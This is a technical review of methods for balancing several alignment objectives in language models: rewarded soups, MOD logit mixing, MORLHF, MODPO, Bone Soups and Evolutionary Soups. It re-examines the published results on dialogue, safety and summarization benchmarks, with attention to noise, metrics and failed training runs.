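RS has no guarantee of this kind. Rame and colleagues' second hypothesis was that every point on the Pareto front can be reached by some merge of the experts. Shi and colleagues show that this does not always hold, using a counterexample network small enough to work through by hand.

Each of the three objectives gives 1 point to a different one of the three possible responses and 0 to the other two. The reference model gives all three responses equal probability, and β = 1. Each expert is a two-layer network that gives its own objective's response a logit of 1 and the others 0. For w = (0, 1/3, 2/3), the best possible model has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant shared by all three.

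Merging in proportions λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ scales both layers of each expert. The layers multiply together, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². To get logits of 1/3 and 2/3, λ₂ and λ₃ would have to be 0.58 and 0.82. These already add up to more than 1, and adding a shared constant to the logits only increases the total, so no merge gives the right model.

Merging loses little reward in this case. Using w as the merging weights gives an average weighted reward of about 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the best model. The theorem shows that merging can miss the optimum, but the loss in a real network could be larger than this or close to zero.

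The second counterexample flips the signs of the query and key matrices, Q and K, which attention uses to compute how much each word draws on the others. The flip leaves an expert's own output unchanged.

Merging the flipped expert with another whose Q and K are nearly the same as the original's gives matrices of about (1 − 2λ)Q and (1 − 2λ)K, where λ is the flipped expert's share. The attention scores are therefore multiplied by about (1 − 2λ)². At a 20% share, they fall to 36% of their original size. At 50%, they are zero, and the layer can no longer use the content of the words to weight them.

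Shi and colleagues tested this on two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. RS and MOD performed about equally well with the models as trained, but RS fell noticeably behind after the researchers flipped the signs in the last two layers of one model.

Experts that share a starting point are unlikely to differ by such a flip, so the result before the flip matters more when choosing a method. It shows that RS can match MOD when the experts are close.

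### When merging and mixing agree

Let θ₀ be the weights of the reference model, d₁ and d₂ the changes that training made to produce the two experts, and f(θ) the logits for the next token. If the changes are small, the logits are nearly linear in them, so f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + J·d, where J holds the slopes at the starting point. Then:

RS: f(θ₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + w₁J·d₁ + w₂J·d₂

MOD: w₁f(θ₀ + d₁) + w₂f(θ₀ + d₂) ≈ (w₁ + w₂)f(θ₀) + w₁J·d₁ + w₂J·d₂

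Since w₁ + w₂ = 1, these are equal. MOD's rule uses log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant for each expert, so the ranking of tokens is the same. A sign-flipped expert is far from θ₀, so the approximation doesn't apply to it.

The result is older than either method. *Low-loss connection of weight vectors* (2020) credits Izmailov and colleagues with showing in 2018 that averaging the weights of nearby networks approximates averaging their outputs to first order. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proves that the two are equivalent when the network is exactly linear in its weights between the two models, but reports that they differ in practice. According to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), the linear approximation becomes more accurate late in training, a phase that closely resembles fine-tuning.

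For two experts, the remaining gap between RS and MOD is roughly proportional to w₁w₂ times the squared distance between the experts, so it is widest near equal weights. In the earlier a × b network, experts at (1, 3) and (3, 1) both output 3, while their equal-weight merge outputs 4. If we move the experts 20 times closer together, to (1.95, 2.05) and (2.05, 1.95), both output 3.9975 and the merge still outputs 4, so the gap is 400 times smaller.

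When training changes only the last linear layer, W, all experts feed it the same features h, and the agreement is exact however far apart they are:

(w₁W₁ + w₂W₂)·h = w₁(W₁·h) + w₂(W₂·h)

The left side is RS and the right side is MOD. RS is the better choice for a developer in this position because it produces the same text with less computation.

Experts normally differ in many layers, so weight averaging and logit averaging agree only to a degree. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of an averaged network are roughly the average of the individual networks' features at each layer, and that accuracy under the two methods rises and falls together. This is encouraging for RS, but the accuracy results are for classification, which needs only one prediction per input. In a long answer, a small difference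 in logits can change one word, which may change everything after it.

### The three tests

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on summaries, dialogue and safety data.

| Test | Reference model | Experts | Prompts scored | Retrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the task | PPO, for quality and faithfulness | 2,000 | MORLHF |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the task | PPO, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor | 2,000 | MORLHF |
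| BeaverTails safety | Alpaca-7B | DPO, for better and for safer answers | 200 | MODPO |

On Reddit summaries, with the weights varied in steps of 0.1, MOD's curve lay generally above those of both RS and MORLHF. The advantage over MORLHF needs explaining, since in theory MOD can at best match a perfect MORLHF run. MORLHF may have been undertrained, because it used the same 100 batches of PPO as the single-objective experts, and balancing two rewards may take longer to learn. The gap may also arise because the curves show raw reward, while all the methods optimize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model that has moved further can therefore score higher on the plot without being better on the full objective.

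In the dialogue experiments, MOD beat RS on all three pairs of objectives. It fell behind MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humor, but the researchers report no such shortfall for helpfulness against harmlessness.

Harmlessness and humor are the pair that conflict least. The harmlessness expert scored 0.61 on humor and the humor expert scored 0.45 on harmlessness, while the helpfulness expert scored negative on both. Perhaps a single PPO run on both rewards can find funny, harmless responses that neither expert learned to favor, such as a joke that deflects a bad request. Perfect experts would still contain enough information to find those responses, but experts that rarely generated them during training might not. Shi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

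The safety test is a better check than the two PPO tests because its experts were trained on labeled pairs of answers, without the Beaver-7B models that scored the results. The PPO tests used the same reward models for training and scoring. However, the safety test used only 200 prompts, which is a small sample.

Shi and colleagues ran the safety test with four penalties, which were the usual KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and α-divergences with α = 0.3 and α = 0.5. Each penalty has its own mixing rule. Among the α-divergences, a larger α gives more weight to the expert that assigns a token a lower probability. If two equally weighted experts assign a token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, the KL rule scores it 0.17 and the rule for α = 0.5 scores it 0.12. For the Jensen–Shannon experts, the researchers used the KL rule instead to avoid numerical problems, so that part of the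 test does not follow the derivation exactly.

MOD's curve was generally above RS's with all four penalties. MODPO could be compared only for KL, where its curve, averaged over three training seeds, covered a slightly larger area than MOD's but was less smooth. MOD is Shi and colleagues' own method, so their report that MODPO did slightly better is fairly credible.

It also fits earlier evidence. Zhou and colleagues had used merged DPO experts, which they called DPO soups, as a baseline on the same kind of safety data, and MODPO consistently beat them at both penalty strengths tried. They used the same two existing reward models to relabel the training pairs and to score the results. Neither group compared all three methods with MORLHF on this data.

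The compute available affects how much the gap between MOD and MODPO matters. Shi and colleagues used three workers for 18 hours to train their PPO and MORLHF models, but only two workers for 3 hours to train DPO and MODPO. Retraining for each balance therefore takes much less compute with MODPO than with MORLHF. A service that offers a few fixed settings might reasonably train a MODPO model for each one and avoid the extra passes that MOD needs for every token.

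Shi and colleagues also report results for models of different sizes, which RS cannot merge: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. These models don't share a reference model, so the derivation no longer applies exactly. With weights of 0.75 on coding, 0.10 on safety and 0.15 on quality, the mixture's toxicity rate on Toxigen was 0.58%, compared with 5% for the coding model alone, and the coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1. The reported 33.3% gain in mathematics is less impressive because it is measured against the coding model, the weakest of the three at mathematics. Both larger models scored higher than the mixture. At equal weights, toxicity fell to 0.01%, but the coding score dropped to 22.0, below all three original models.

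### Where the 12.8% comes from

The best-known number from this work is MOD's 12.8% improvement over RS, using the dialogue experts with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor weighted equally. MOD scored 0.15, 0.50 and 0.67 on the three objectives, an average of 0.44. RS scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46, an average of 0.39. The 12.8% comes from dividing 0.44 by 0.39.

The improvement is better expressed as 0.05 reward points than as a percentage, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 point to every score would change nothing about the responses, but the averages would be 1.44 and 1.39 and the improvement would be 3.6%. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would make it 56%.

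Shi and colleagues report nine other mixtures in an appendix, and the table gives the weighted score for each. The last column, calculated from their scores for the three experts, shows the weighted score the user would get from the best expert alone.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | MOD | RS | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |
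| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humor) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humor) |
| equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humor) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humor) |

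MOD scores higher than RS in seven of the ten mixtures and averages 0.79 over all ten, compared with 0.73 for RS. The three mixtures where RS leads all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. In all ten mixtures, RS is more helpful than MOD but less harmless and less funny. The same w therefore produces a model that favors helpfulness more with RS than with MOD, which helps RS when the user cares mostly about helpfulness.

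Some of MOD's lead may come from this tilt, and different merging proportions could reduce it. Rame and colleagues allow the proportions to differ from w, but here RS used w itself. Among the ten MOD and ten RS mixtures, no mixture from one method dominates a mixture from the other on all three objectives. Ten points per method cover a three-dimensional front too sparsely to prove that the fronts are equally good, but the result does mean that MOD's advantage in this table depends on scoring both methods at the same w.

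The equal-weights result is also a problem for Rame and colleagues' first hypothesis, that a merge should score at least the experts' average on every objective. The experts averaged 0.31 on harmlessness and 0.60 on humor, while RS scored 0.22 and 0.46. Sending each request to a randomly chosen expert would have given a weighted score of 0.41, slightly better than RS and slightly worse than MOD.

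More surprisingly, the last column shows that one unmixed expert has a higher weighted score than either method for all ten sets of weights. With equal weights, the humor expert alone scores 0.66, 1.5 times MOD's score. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because MOD is designed to maximize reward minus the KL penalty. When the experts' changes to the reference model conflict, they partly cancel, so the mixture may stay closer to that model and get a lower raw reward.

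The weighted score is a doubtful guide to what users want. Someone who asks for equal parts of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor is unlikely to be happy with the humor expert, which scores −0.11 on helpfulness, against 1.91 for the helpfulness expert. The weighted score also adds the three rewards without rescaling them.

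## The 2025 Bone Soups tests on HH-RLHF

Shi and colleagues ran RS as a baseline for their own method, so a ranking from another group is useful. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both RS and MOD on HH-RLHF dialogue, and comes from a different group than *UniARM*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own merging method, also called Bone Soups, and had little stake in which baseline came second. Their ranking of RS and MOD therefore deserves more trust than the size of their own method's lead.

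### The setup

Bone Soups fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with low-rank adapters, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.2. Responses were limited to 128 tokens. It used the same reward models both to train the experts and to score the results, taking them from Shi and colleagues' work on dialogue. On HH-RLHF's test pairs, the helpfulness model matches the human labelers' choices 72.6% of the time and the harmlessness model 73.7%.

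Bone Soups reports two dialogue tests, helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humor, and one test on Reddit summaries. Each used 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. (The appendix gives the number as ten but lists 11.) The main baselines were RS, MOD and Rewards-in-Context. MODPO appears only in an appendix, with five weightings and no humor test. None of the three tests includes MORLHF.

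### Training on mixtures

RS trains each expert on one reward, while Bone Soups trains each on a mixture of all of them. With two objectives and a main share of 0.7, the two training rewards are:

h₁ = 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂

h₂ = 0.3R₁ + 0.7R₂

The paper calls the main share β, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Xie and colleagues tried main shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training at each for 20% of the usual steps, and kept the value that gave the largest hypervolume.

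The user's weights now need converting, because the first model already carries 30% of the second objective. If the merging coefficients are λ₁ and λ₂, the merge represents a share 0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ of the first objective. Setting this equal to w₁, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, gives

λ₁ = (w₁ − 0.3) / 0.4

| Requested w₁ | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
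| 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.75 | −0.75 |

At w₁ = 0.7, the user gets the first model. Above 0.7, λ₂ turns negative. For a user who wants only the first objective, the merge is 1.75θ₁ − 0.75θ₂, or θ₁ + 0.75(θ₁ − θ₂), which moves past the first model, directly away from the second. Below 0.3, λ₁ turns negative and the merge moves past the second model, away from the first. Six of the 11 weightings lie outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so at this setting more than half of the points on the curve are extrapolated.

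If training on a 70/30 mix of the two rewards produced exactly the 70/30 weighted average of the two pure experts, the conversion would undo the mixing and return the same merge as RS. Bone Soups can differ from RS only because the trained weights don't vary linearly with the reward mix.

*Bone Soups* gives an example with two parameters, x and y. The first reward is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and the second is −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², so the second is four times as sensitive to y. At equal weights, the best model is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. RS merges the models trained on each reward alone, (1, 1) and (3, −1), into (2, 0), which scores only −3.5. Rame and colleagues' bound described this weakness. Merging two models trained on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures of the rewards nearly removes it, giving about (2, −0.58), which is within 0.001 of the best score.

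At the ends of the curve, however, RS does better than Bone Soups. When the user wants only the first reward, RS returns the first expert, which scores a perfect 0 by definition. Bone Soups has to extrapolate to about (1, 0.06), which scores −0.87 on that reward.

Xie and colleagues also prove a theorem for the simpler case where each reward falls equally fast in every direction, but the two rewards fall at different rates. With a main share of 0.7, Bone Soups beats RS in this case for any w₁ between about 0.12 and 0.88. They take this as proof that the Bone Soups front is usually better. That seems to me a misreading of the mathematics, because every mixed expert in this case lies on the straight line between the pure ones.

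Both methods therefore search the same line and differ only in which point they return for a given w. RS would also reach the optimum if someone tuned its proportions. Only the two-parameter example supports the claim of a better front, because its best model lies off the line.

After merging, Bone Soups moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the reference model, with the distance chosen on validation data. To first order, moving 50% further makes every shift in log-probability 50% larger, much as lowering the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.13 in training would. A looser KL penalty raises raw reward for almost any method, and Xie and colleagues describe no such step for RS or MOD.

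### The scores

Controllability, the last column below, is the share of pairs of weightings whose models rank in the right order. A user who asks for more helpfulness than another should get a more helpful and less harmless model.

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | RS | 1.06 | 1.70 | 0.84 |
| | MOD | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
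| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| | MODPO (5 weightings) | 0.93 | −0.57 | 1.00 |
| | Bone Soups | 1.24 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness, humor | RS | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| | MOD | 1.09 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| | Bone Soups | 1.24 | 2.06 | 1.00 |
| Summary faithfulness, preference | RS | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| | MOD | 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.23 | 2.03 | 0.82 |
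| | MODPO (5 weightings) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| | Bone Soups | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 |

Whether RS or MOD has the larger hypervolume depends on the objectives. MOD leads for helpfulness against harmlessness, 1.08 to 1.06, and RS leads for helpfulness against humor, 1.12 to 1.09. The February preprint of *Bone Soups* (2025) has the same figures. In Shi and colleagues' own dialogue experiments, MOD beat RS on both pairs of objectives.

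On harmlessness, MOD's lead over RS is much clearer in the inner product (0.13) than in the hypervolume (0.02). RS's controllability score of 0.84 may explain the difference. Eleven weightings make 55 pairs, so this score means that RS got nine pairs wrong. All 11 RS models are on its front, so none is worse than another on both objectives. In those nine pairs, the user who asked for more helpfulness therefore got the less helpful and more harmless model. Such swaps don't affect hypervolume, and by that measure RS's trade-offs were about as good as MOD's.

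Rewards-in-Context has the worst hypervolume on dialogue and the best on summaries, where only six of its 11 models are on the Pareto front. Its summaries also fall in a different range of scores from the other methods' summaries, so its high hypervolume doesn't mean that it offers better trade-offs throughout.

Xie and colleagues define hypervolume relative to a reference point but don't give its position. The inner products can't be plain averages of the plotted scores. In the summary plot, faithfulness runs from about −0.7 to −0.5 and preference from about 0.4 to 1, so the average weighted score could hardly exceed 0.3, but the table gives 1.13 for RS. The researchers presumably shifted or rescaled the scores first. Methods can still be compared within one test, but percentage gains in inner product aren't meaningful.

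MODPO's poor results here may understate how well the method works. Its five weightings run from 0.1 to 0.9, leaving out 0 and 1, which reduces the area its front can cover. Xie and colleagues suspect that the reward models gave the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs scores too similar for DPO to learn much, whereas PPO can sample new responses. That would be a problem with this dataset as much as with MODPO. On Shi and colleagues' safety data, MODPO did slightly better than MOD.

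### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that PPO is unstable, and repeated one experiment with three random seeds. That experiment was on long-form question answering, with the smaller T5-large model, and its plots don't include MOD. They report no repeats for the dialogue tests, so their tables can't show whether a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would appear again in a second run.

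A later paper, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), gives a rough idea of the noise. It reports RS runs with five seeds on Llama 2 7B, using the same reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, but with dialogue prompts from BeaverTails instead of HH-RLHF.

| Objectives | RS hypervolume, five seeds (Lee and colleagues) | Standard deviation, % of mean | RS–MOD gap, % of RS (Xie and colleagues) |
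|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Helpfulness, humor | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Summaries | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The gaps on humor and summaries are about one standard deviation, too small to rank the methods. The gap on harmlessness is about two standard deviations, which is suggestive at most. These percentages depend on each paper's reference point, and comparing two separately trained methods adds the noise of both. But RS and MOD can use the same experts, and then some of the noise would affect both equally and matter less.

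*Bone Soups* reports a hypervolume of 1.24 for its own method in the main comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness, but 1.16 in the comparison with MODPO. The use of only five weightings does not seem to explain the drop, because the summary figures are identical in both comparisons. The cause is unclear, but the difference of 0.08 is four times the gap between RS and MOD.

The swap between harmlessness and humor is therefore weak evidence that RS works better on one pair and MOD on the other. MOD's better ordering on harmlessness is a larger effect, but it also comes from a single reported run.

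### Which experts to merge

Bone Soups' lead is too large to dismiss as noise. Its hypervolume exceeds those of RS and MOD by 0.16 to 0.18 on harmlessness, 0.12 to 0.15 on humor and about 0.50 on summaries. RS and MOD, which both combine single-reward experts, differ by at most 0.03. In these tests, the choice of experts and the extra tuning mattered far more than whether the method averaged weights or predictions.

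Some of Bone Soups' lead comes from the extra step away from the reference model. Xie and colleagues plot Bone Soups with and without this step on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the step improves the front. Lee and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method and had no reason to favor Bone Soups, left the step out because the released code tunes it on validation data that overlap the training data. They also fixed the main share at 0.7. Bone Soups still beat RS, with mean hypervolumes of 9.48 against 8.79 on harmlessness, 6.98 against 5.54 on humor and 1.47 against 0.92 on summaries.

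The question-answering experiments give some clues about where the rest comes from. They cover three pairs of objectives, drawn from factuality, relevance and completeness. Bone Soups' hypervolumes were 0.35, 0.86 and 0.20, compared with 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17 for RS. Xie and colleagues also tried eight other recipes for mixing the rewards, chosen more or less at random, and all eight ranked above RS on all three pairs. Mixing the rewards therefore seems to matter more than the exact mixture.

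One reason may be that single-reward training produces worse experts. The KL divergence of a model trained on factuality alone rose quickly and reached the limit at which training stops. Models trained mostly on factuality, but with some weight on relevance and completeness, learned more steadily and ended up more factual. A policy trained on a single reward model can exploit that model's mistakes, and a second reward may limit this. If the same thing happens on HH-RLHF, RS and MOD both start from experts that are not especially good at their own objective.

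The better experts help little without the conversion, however. When Xie and colleagues merged the mixed-reward models using w directly, the result was worse than RS on factuality against completeness and only slightly better on the other two pairs. With a main share of 0.7, a user who asks only for factuality would then get a model trained 30% on something else.

MORLHF was also a baseline, but its fronts had only two or three points for each pair of objectives, too few to compare hypervolume fairly. With all three objectives, the MORLHF front dominated the RS front, and the Bone Soups front dominated both. GPT-4, used as a judge of factuality and relevance, also ranked Bone Soups above RS, but Xie and colleagues used no human judges.

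The advantage of mixed-reward experts need not belong to weight averaging. In the derivation of MOD, raising each expert's probability to the power λ and multiplying gives

p₁^λ₁ × p₂^λ₂ ∝ π_ref · exp( (λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂) / β )

where β is again the KL coefficient. The conversion makes λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ equal to w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, even when one λ is negative. With perfect experts, MOD could therefore use the Bone Soups models and still produce exactly the balance the user requested. Xie and colleagues compared MOD on single-reward experts with merging on mixed-reward ones, so their result can't separate the effect of the experts from the effect of how they are combined.

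## The 2026 re-run on three tasks

The Bone Soups dialogue tests did not include MORLHF, so they could not be used to measure how far merging and mixing fall short of retraining. Kong and colleagues ran RS, MORLHF and MOD as baselines for Evolutionary Soups on BeaverTails, summaries and HH-RLHF dialogue. Their published scores at every weighting show that some of the averages depend heavily on a few odd MORLHF runs.

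### Three tasks on one base model

All the experts are low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. The adapters change only the feed-forward layers, so every expert has the same attention matrices and the sign flip in Shi and colleagues' counterexample can't occur.

Evolutionary Soups uses a small gating network that reads the model's internal state at each layer and sets how much each expert contributes there. An evolutionary search produces a set of these networks, and each user gets the one that scores best for their w.

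| Task | Objectives | Weightings | Test prompts | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | helpfulness, safety | 11 | 834 | 0.1 |
| Summaries | quality, faithfulness, OpenAssistant score | 21 | 2,723 | 0.05 |
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness, humor | 21 | 2,041 | 0.2 |

MORLHF took 53 training runs. As in most of these experiments, the reward models used in training also scored the results. The third objective in the summary task comes from the OpenAssistant model that Rame and colleagues used in their assistant task. Kong and colleagues describe it as a measure of similarity to the source text, but the model predicts which answer a person would prefer.

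On each objective, 0 is the worst average score that any run of any method reached, and 1 is the best. Adding or removing a baseline can therefore change every method's scores. The expert for an objective doesn't always score 1. On summaries, the faithfulness expert scored 0.77 on faithfulness, while a Rewards-in-Context model reached 1.00.

The RS scores are averages over three random seeds, while MOD and MORLHF had one run each. The published settings list the seeds under text generation, not training, so the three RS runs may share the same experts. If so, they don't measure how much PPO varies between training runs.

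### The averages

For linear utility, higher is better. For Tchebyshev distance, lower is better.

| Task | Mean score | RS | MORLHF | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Linear utility | 0.750 | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| | Tchebyshev distance | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.202 |
| Summaries | Linear utility | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.670 |
| | Tchebyshev distance | 0.200 | 0.268 | 0.199 |
| HH-RLHF | Linear utility | 0.701 | 0.746 | 0.700 |
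| | Tchebyshev distance | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.169 |

MORLHF ranks last on BeaverTails and summaries and first on HH-RLHF, by both linear utility and Tchebyshev distance. The order of RS and MOD depends on the measure in two of the three tasks. On BeaverTails, MOD has the higher linear utility and RS has the better Tchebyshev distance. On HH-RLHF, RS has the higher utility and MOD has the better distance, though the distances differ by only 0.0009 (0.1694 for RS and 0.1685 for MOD).

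Most of the gaps between RS and MOD are too small to matter. When all the weight is on one objective, both methods return the same unmixed expert and should get the same score. Across the eight such weightings in the three tasks, however, their scores differ by up to 0.004. Of the six gaps in the table, only the linear utility gap on summaries (0.005) and the Tchebyshev gap on BeaverTails (0.011) are larger than that.

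### The safety end of BeaverTails

At w = (0, 1), all the weight is on safety, so MORLHF trains on the same reward as the safety expert, and RS and MOD return that expert. RS and MOD score 0.960 and MORLHF scores 0.651, although all three should score about the same.

The way the methods combine objectives can't explain this gap, because there is nothing to combine. The cause must lie in the training.

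A PPO run that went wrong is a more likely cause than extra supervised fine-tuning of the experts. Kong and colleagues write that each expert goes through supervised fine-tuning and PPO toward its own objective, which could mean that the experts had extra fine-tuning. However, their table of GPU hours lists one supervised stage of the same length for both methods, and the remaining hours are the same per expert as per MORLHF run. The listed PPO settings are also identical.

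The other seven single-objective weightings support this, since MORLHF is within 0.05 of the experts at all of them, compared with a gap of 0.31 here. Rewards-in-Context also did poorly when safety was the only objective, scoring just 0.11 on it.

The next MORLHF run, at w = (0.1, 0.9), also did badly. Its linear utility is 0.486, against 0.870 for RS. We can work out what happened by combining the two published scores, since for a single run

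1 − linear utility = w₁(1 − score₁) + w₂(1 − score₂)

and the Tchebyshev distance is the larger of the two terms on the right. Here the left side is 0.514 and the distance is 0.416, which leaves 0.098 for the smaller term. The helpfulness term can't exceed its weight of 0.1, so it must be the smaller one. The model therefore scores about 0.02 on helpfulness and 0.54 on safety. The safety expert scores about 0.06 and 0.96, so this run is worse on both objectives.

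The run at w = (0.4, 0.6) is odd in the opposite direction. Its linear utility (0.7366) and Tchebyshev distance (0.2634) add up to exactly 1, so the smaller term is zero and the model has the top score on one objective. That objective is almost certainly safety, because the MORLHF run for helpfulness alone has the top helpfulness score. So the run with 60% of the weight on safety produced the safest model of any method, while the run with 100% scored only 0.65. The choice of weights can't explain this, though random variation between PPO runs could.

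The ranking on BeaverTails depends on how one treats these runs. The top row below is Kong and colleagues' result, and the other rows are calculated from their published table.

| Mean linear utility on BeaverTails | RS | MORLHF | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 weightings | 0.750 | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| Without the two most safety-weighted points | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.715 |
| Safety expert replaces the MORLHF run at (0, 1) | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.751 |
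| Safety expert replaces the MORLHF runs at (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Leaving out the two points moves MORLHF from last place to first. The Tchebyshev order changes in the same way, with MORLHF at 0.203, RS at 0.218 and MOD at 0.231. This favors MORLHF, because the two dropped runs were the ones that hurt it most and were chosen after seeing the results.

Replacing a failed run is easier to defend. At (0, 1), the safety expert is by definition a MORLHF model, so a developer who had both models would use the better one. MORLHF still ranks last after this one replacement, and it takes the lead only if the developer also uses the safety expert at (0.1, 0.9).

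MORLHF leads more consistently on the rest of the curve, with the highest linear utility of the three methods at all seven weightings that put at least 40% on helpfulness. Its lead is under 0.02 when helpfulness is weighted at 70% or more.

A developer with all 11 MORLHF models could do better still by choosing among them at each setting, regardless of the w each was trained for. Using the (0.4, 0.6) model at the four most safety-weighted settings would raise MORLHF's mean to 0.81. Kong and colleagues allowed this kind of choice for their own method, which averaged 0.776. The MORLHF figure is optimistic because the model is chosen using scores from the test prompts.

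MORLHF can't serve as an upper bound on what full training can achieve, although Kong and colleagues present it as one. It had one run per weighting, and it scored 0.31 below the safety expert on the safety expert's own objective.

### How MOD moves between the experts

The same arithmetic gives MOD's two scores at each mixed weighting on BeaverTails.

| Requested helpfulness, safety | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
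|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42 or 0.51 | 0.51 or 0.42 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

(Several rows also fit a second pair of scores. Those pairs would make some models more helpful when the user asked for safety, so the table leaves them out.)

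MOD's output barely changes with w until the weights are nearly equal, then switches from one expert to the other. Users essentially get the safety expert if they ask for 30% helpfulness and the helpfulness expert if they ask for 70%. The equal mixture has a linear utility of 0.463, lower than the score of about 0.5 that either expert would get alone.

This may be partly because Kong and colleagues always take the most probable token when decoding. An answer to a risky request usually opens with either a refusal or some advice, and both experts are then likely to continue what the opening began. A change in w that doesn't alter the opening words may hardly alter the response. The BeaverTails experts also trained for five epochs with a KL coefficient of 0.1, compared with one epoch at 0.2 for HH-RLHF, so they could diverge more from each other.

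The shape of the front could also matter. *One Model for All* (He, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small game where an agent fishes or collects wood at each step. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the best possible totals of fish and wood always add up to 100, and the front is a straight line. If fish has a weight of 0.6, fishing is worth 0.3 per step on average and collecting wood 0.2, so the agent should only fish. In the paper's experiment, PPO agents trained on weighted sums did tend to favor one resource heavily. MOD also aims to maximize a weighted sum, so a nearly straight front would push it toward one expert or the other. The KL penalty should make that shift more gradual, but perhaps not by much with these experts.

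RS seems to move more gradually. Its scores are averages over seeds, so the arithmetic gives only rough values, but at (0.4, 0.6) it is clearly an intermediate model, with about 0.4 to 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.6 to 0.7 on safety. This explains why the two measures disagree about RS and MOD on BeaverTails. At (0.4, 0.6), MOD has the higher linear utility (0.593 against 0.555) because it is still almost the safety expert and safety has the larger weight. RS has the better Tchebyshev distance (0.250 against 0.366) because it keeps some helpfulness, while MOD loses nearly all of it. Most of RS's lead in Tchebyshev distance comes from that one weighting.

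Mixing doesn't raise the average linear utility on this task either. A service that used the safety expert whenever safety had at least half the weight, and the helpfulness expert otherwise, would average about 0.76, slightly more than RS or MOD. Similarly, one of Shi and colleagues' dialogue experts, unmixed, had a higher weighted score than either method at every weighting.

### One reward dominates the summaries

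MORLHF beats MOD on linear utility at 12 of the 21 summary weightings but has a lower average. Much of the shortfall comes from the five weightings that put 20% on the OpenAssistant score. At each of the five, MORLHF scores 0.05 to 0.29 below both RS and MOD.

The largest loss is at 80% quality and 20% OpenAssistant score, where MORLHF's linear utility is 0.458 and MOD's is 0.746. MORLHF's model scores 0.34 on quality and 0.92 on the OpenAssistant measure. With all the weight on quality, MORLHF had scored 1.00 on it. Moving just a fifth of the weight to the other reward removed most of that. MOD, at the same 80/20 weights, probably kept about 0.89 on quality and scored about 0.16 on the OpenAssistant measure. (The published figures also fit 0.79 and 0.57, but then MOD would score higher on the OpenAssistant measure with 20% of the weight on it than with 40%.)

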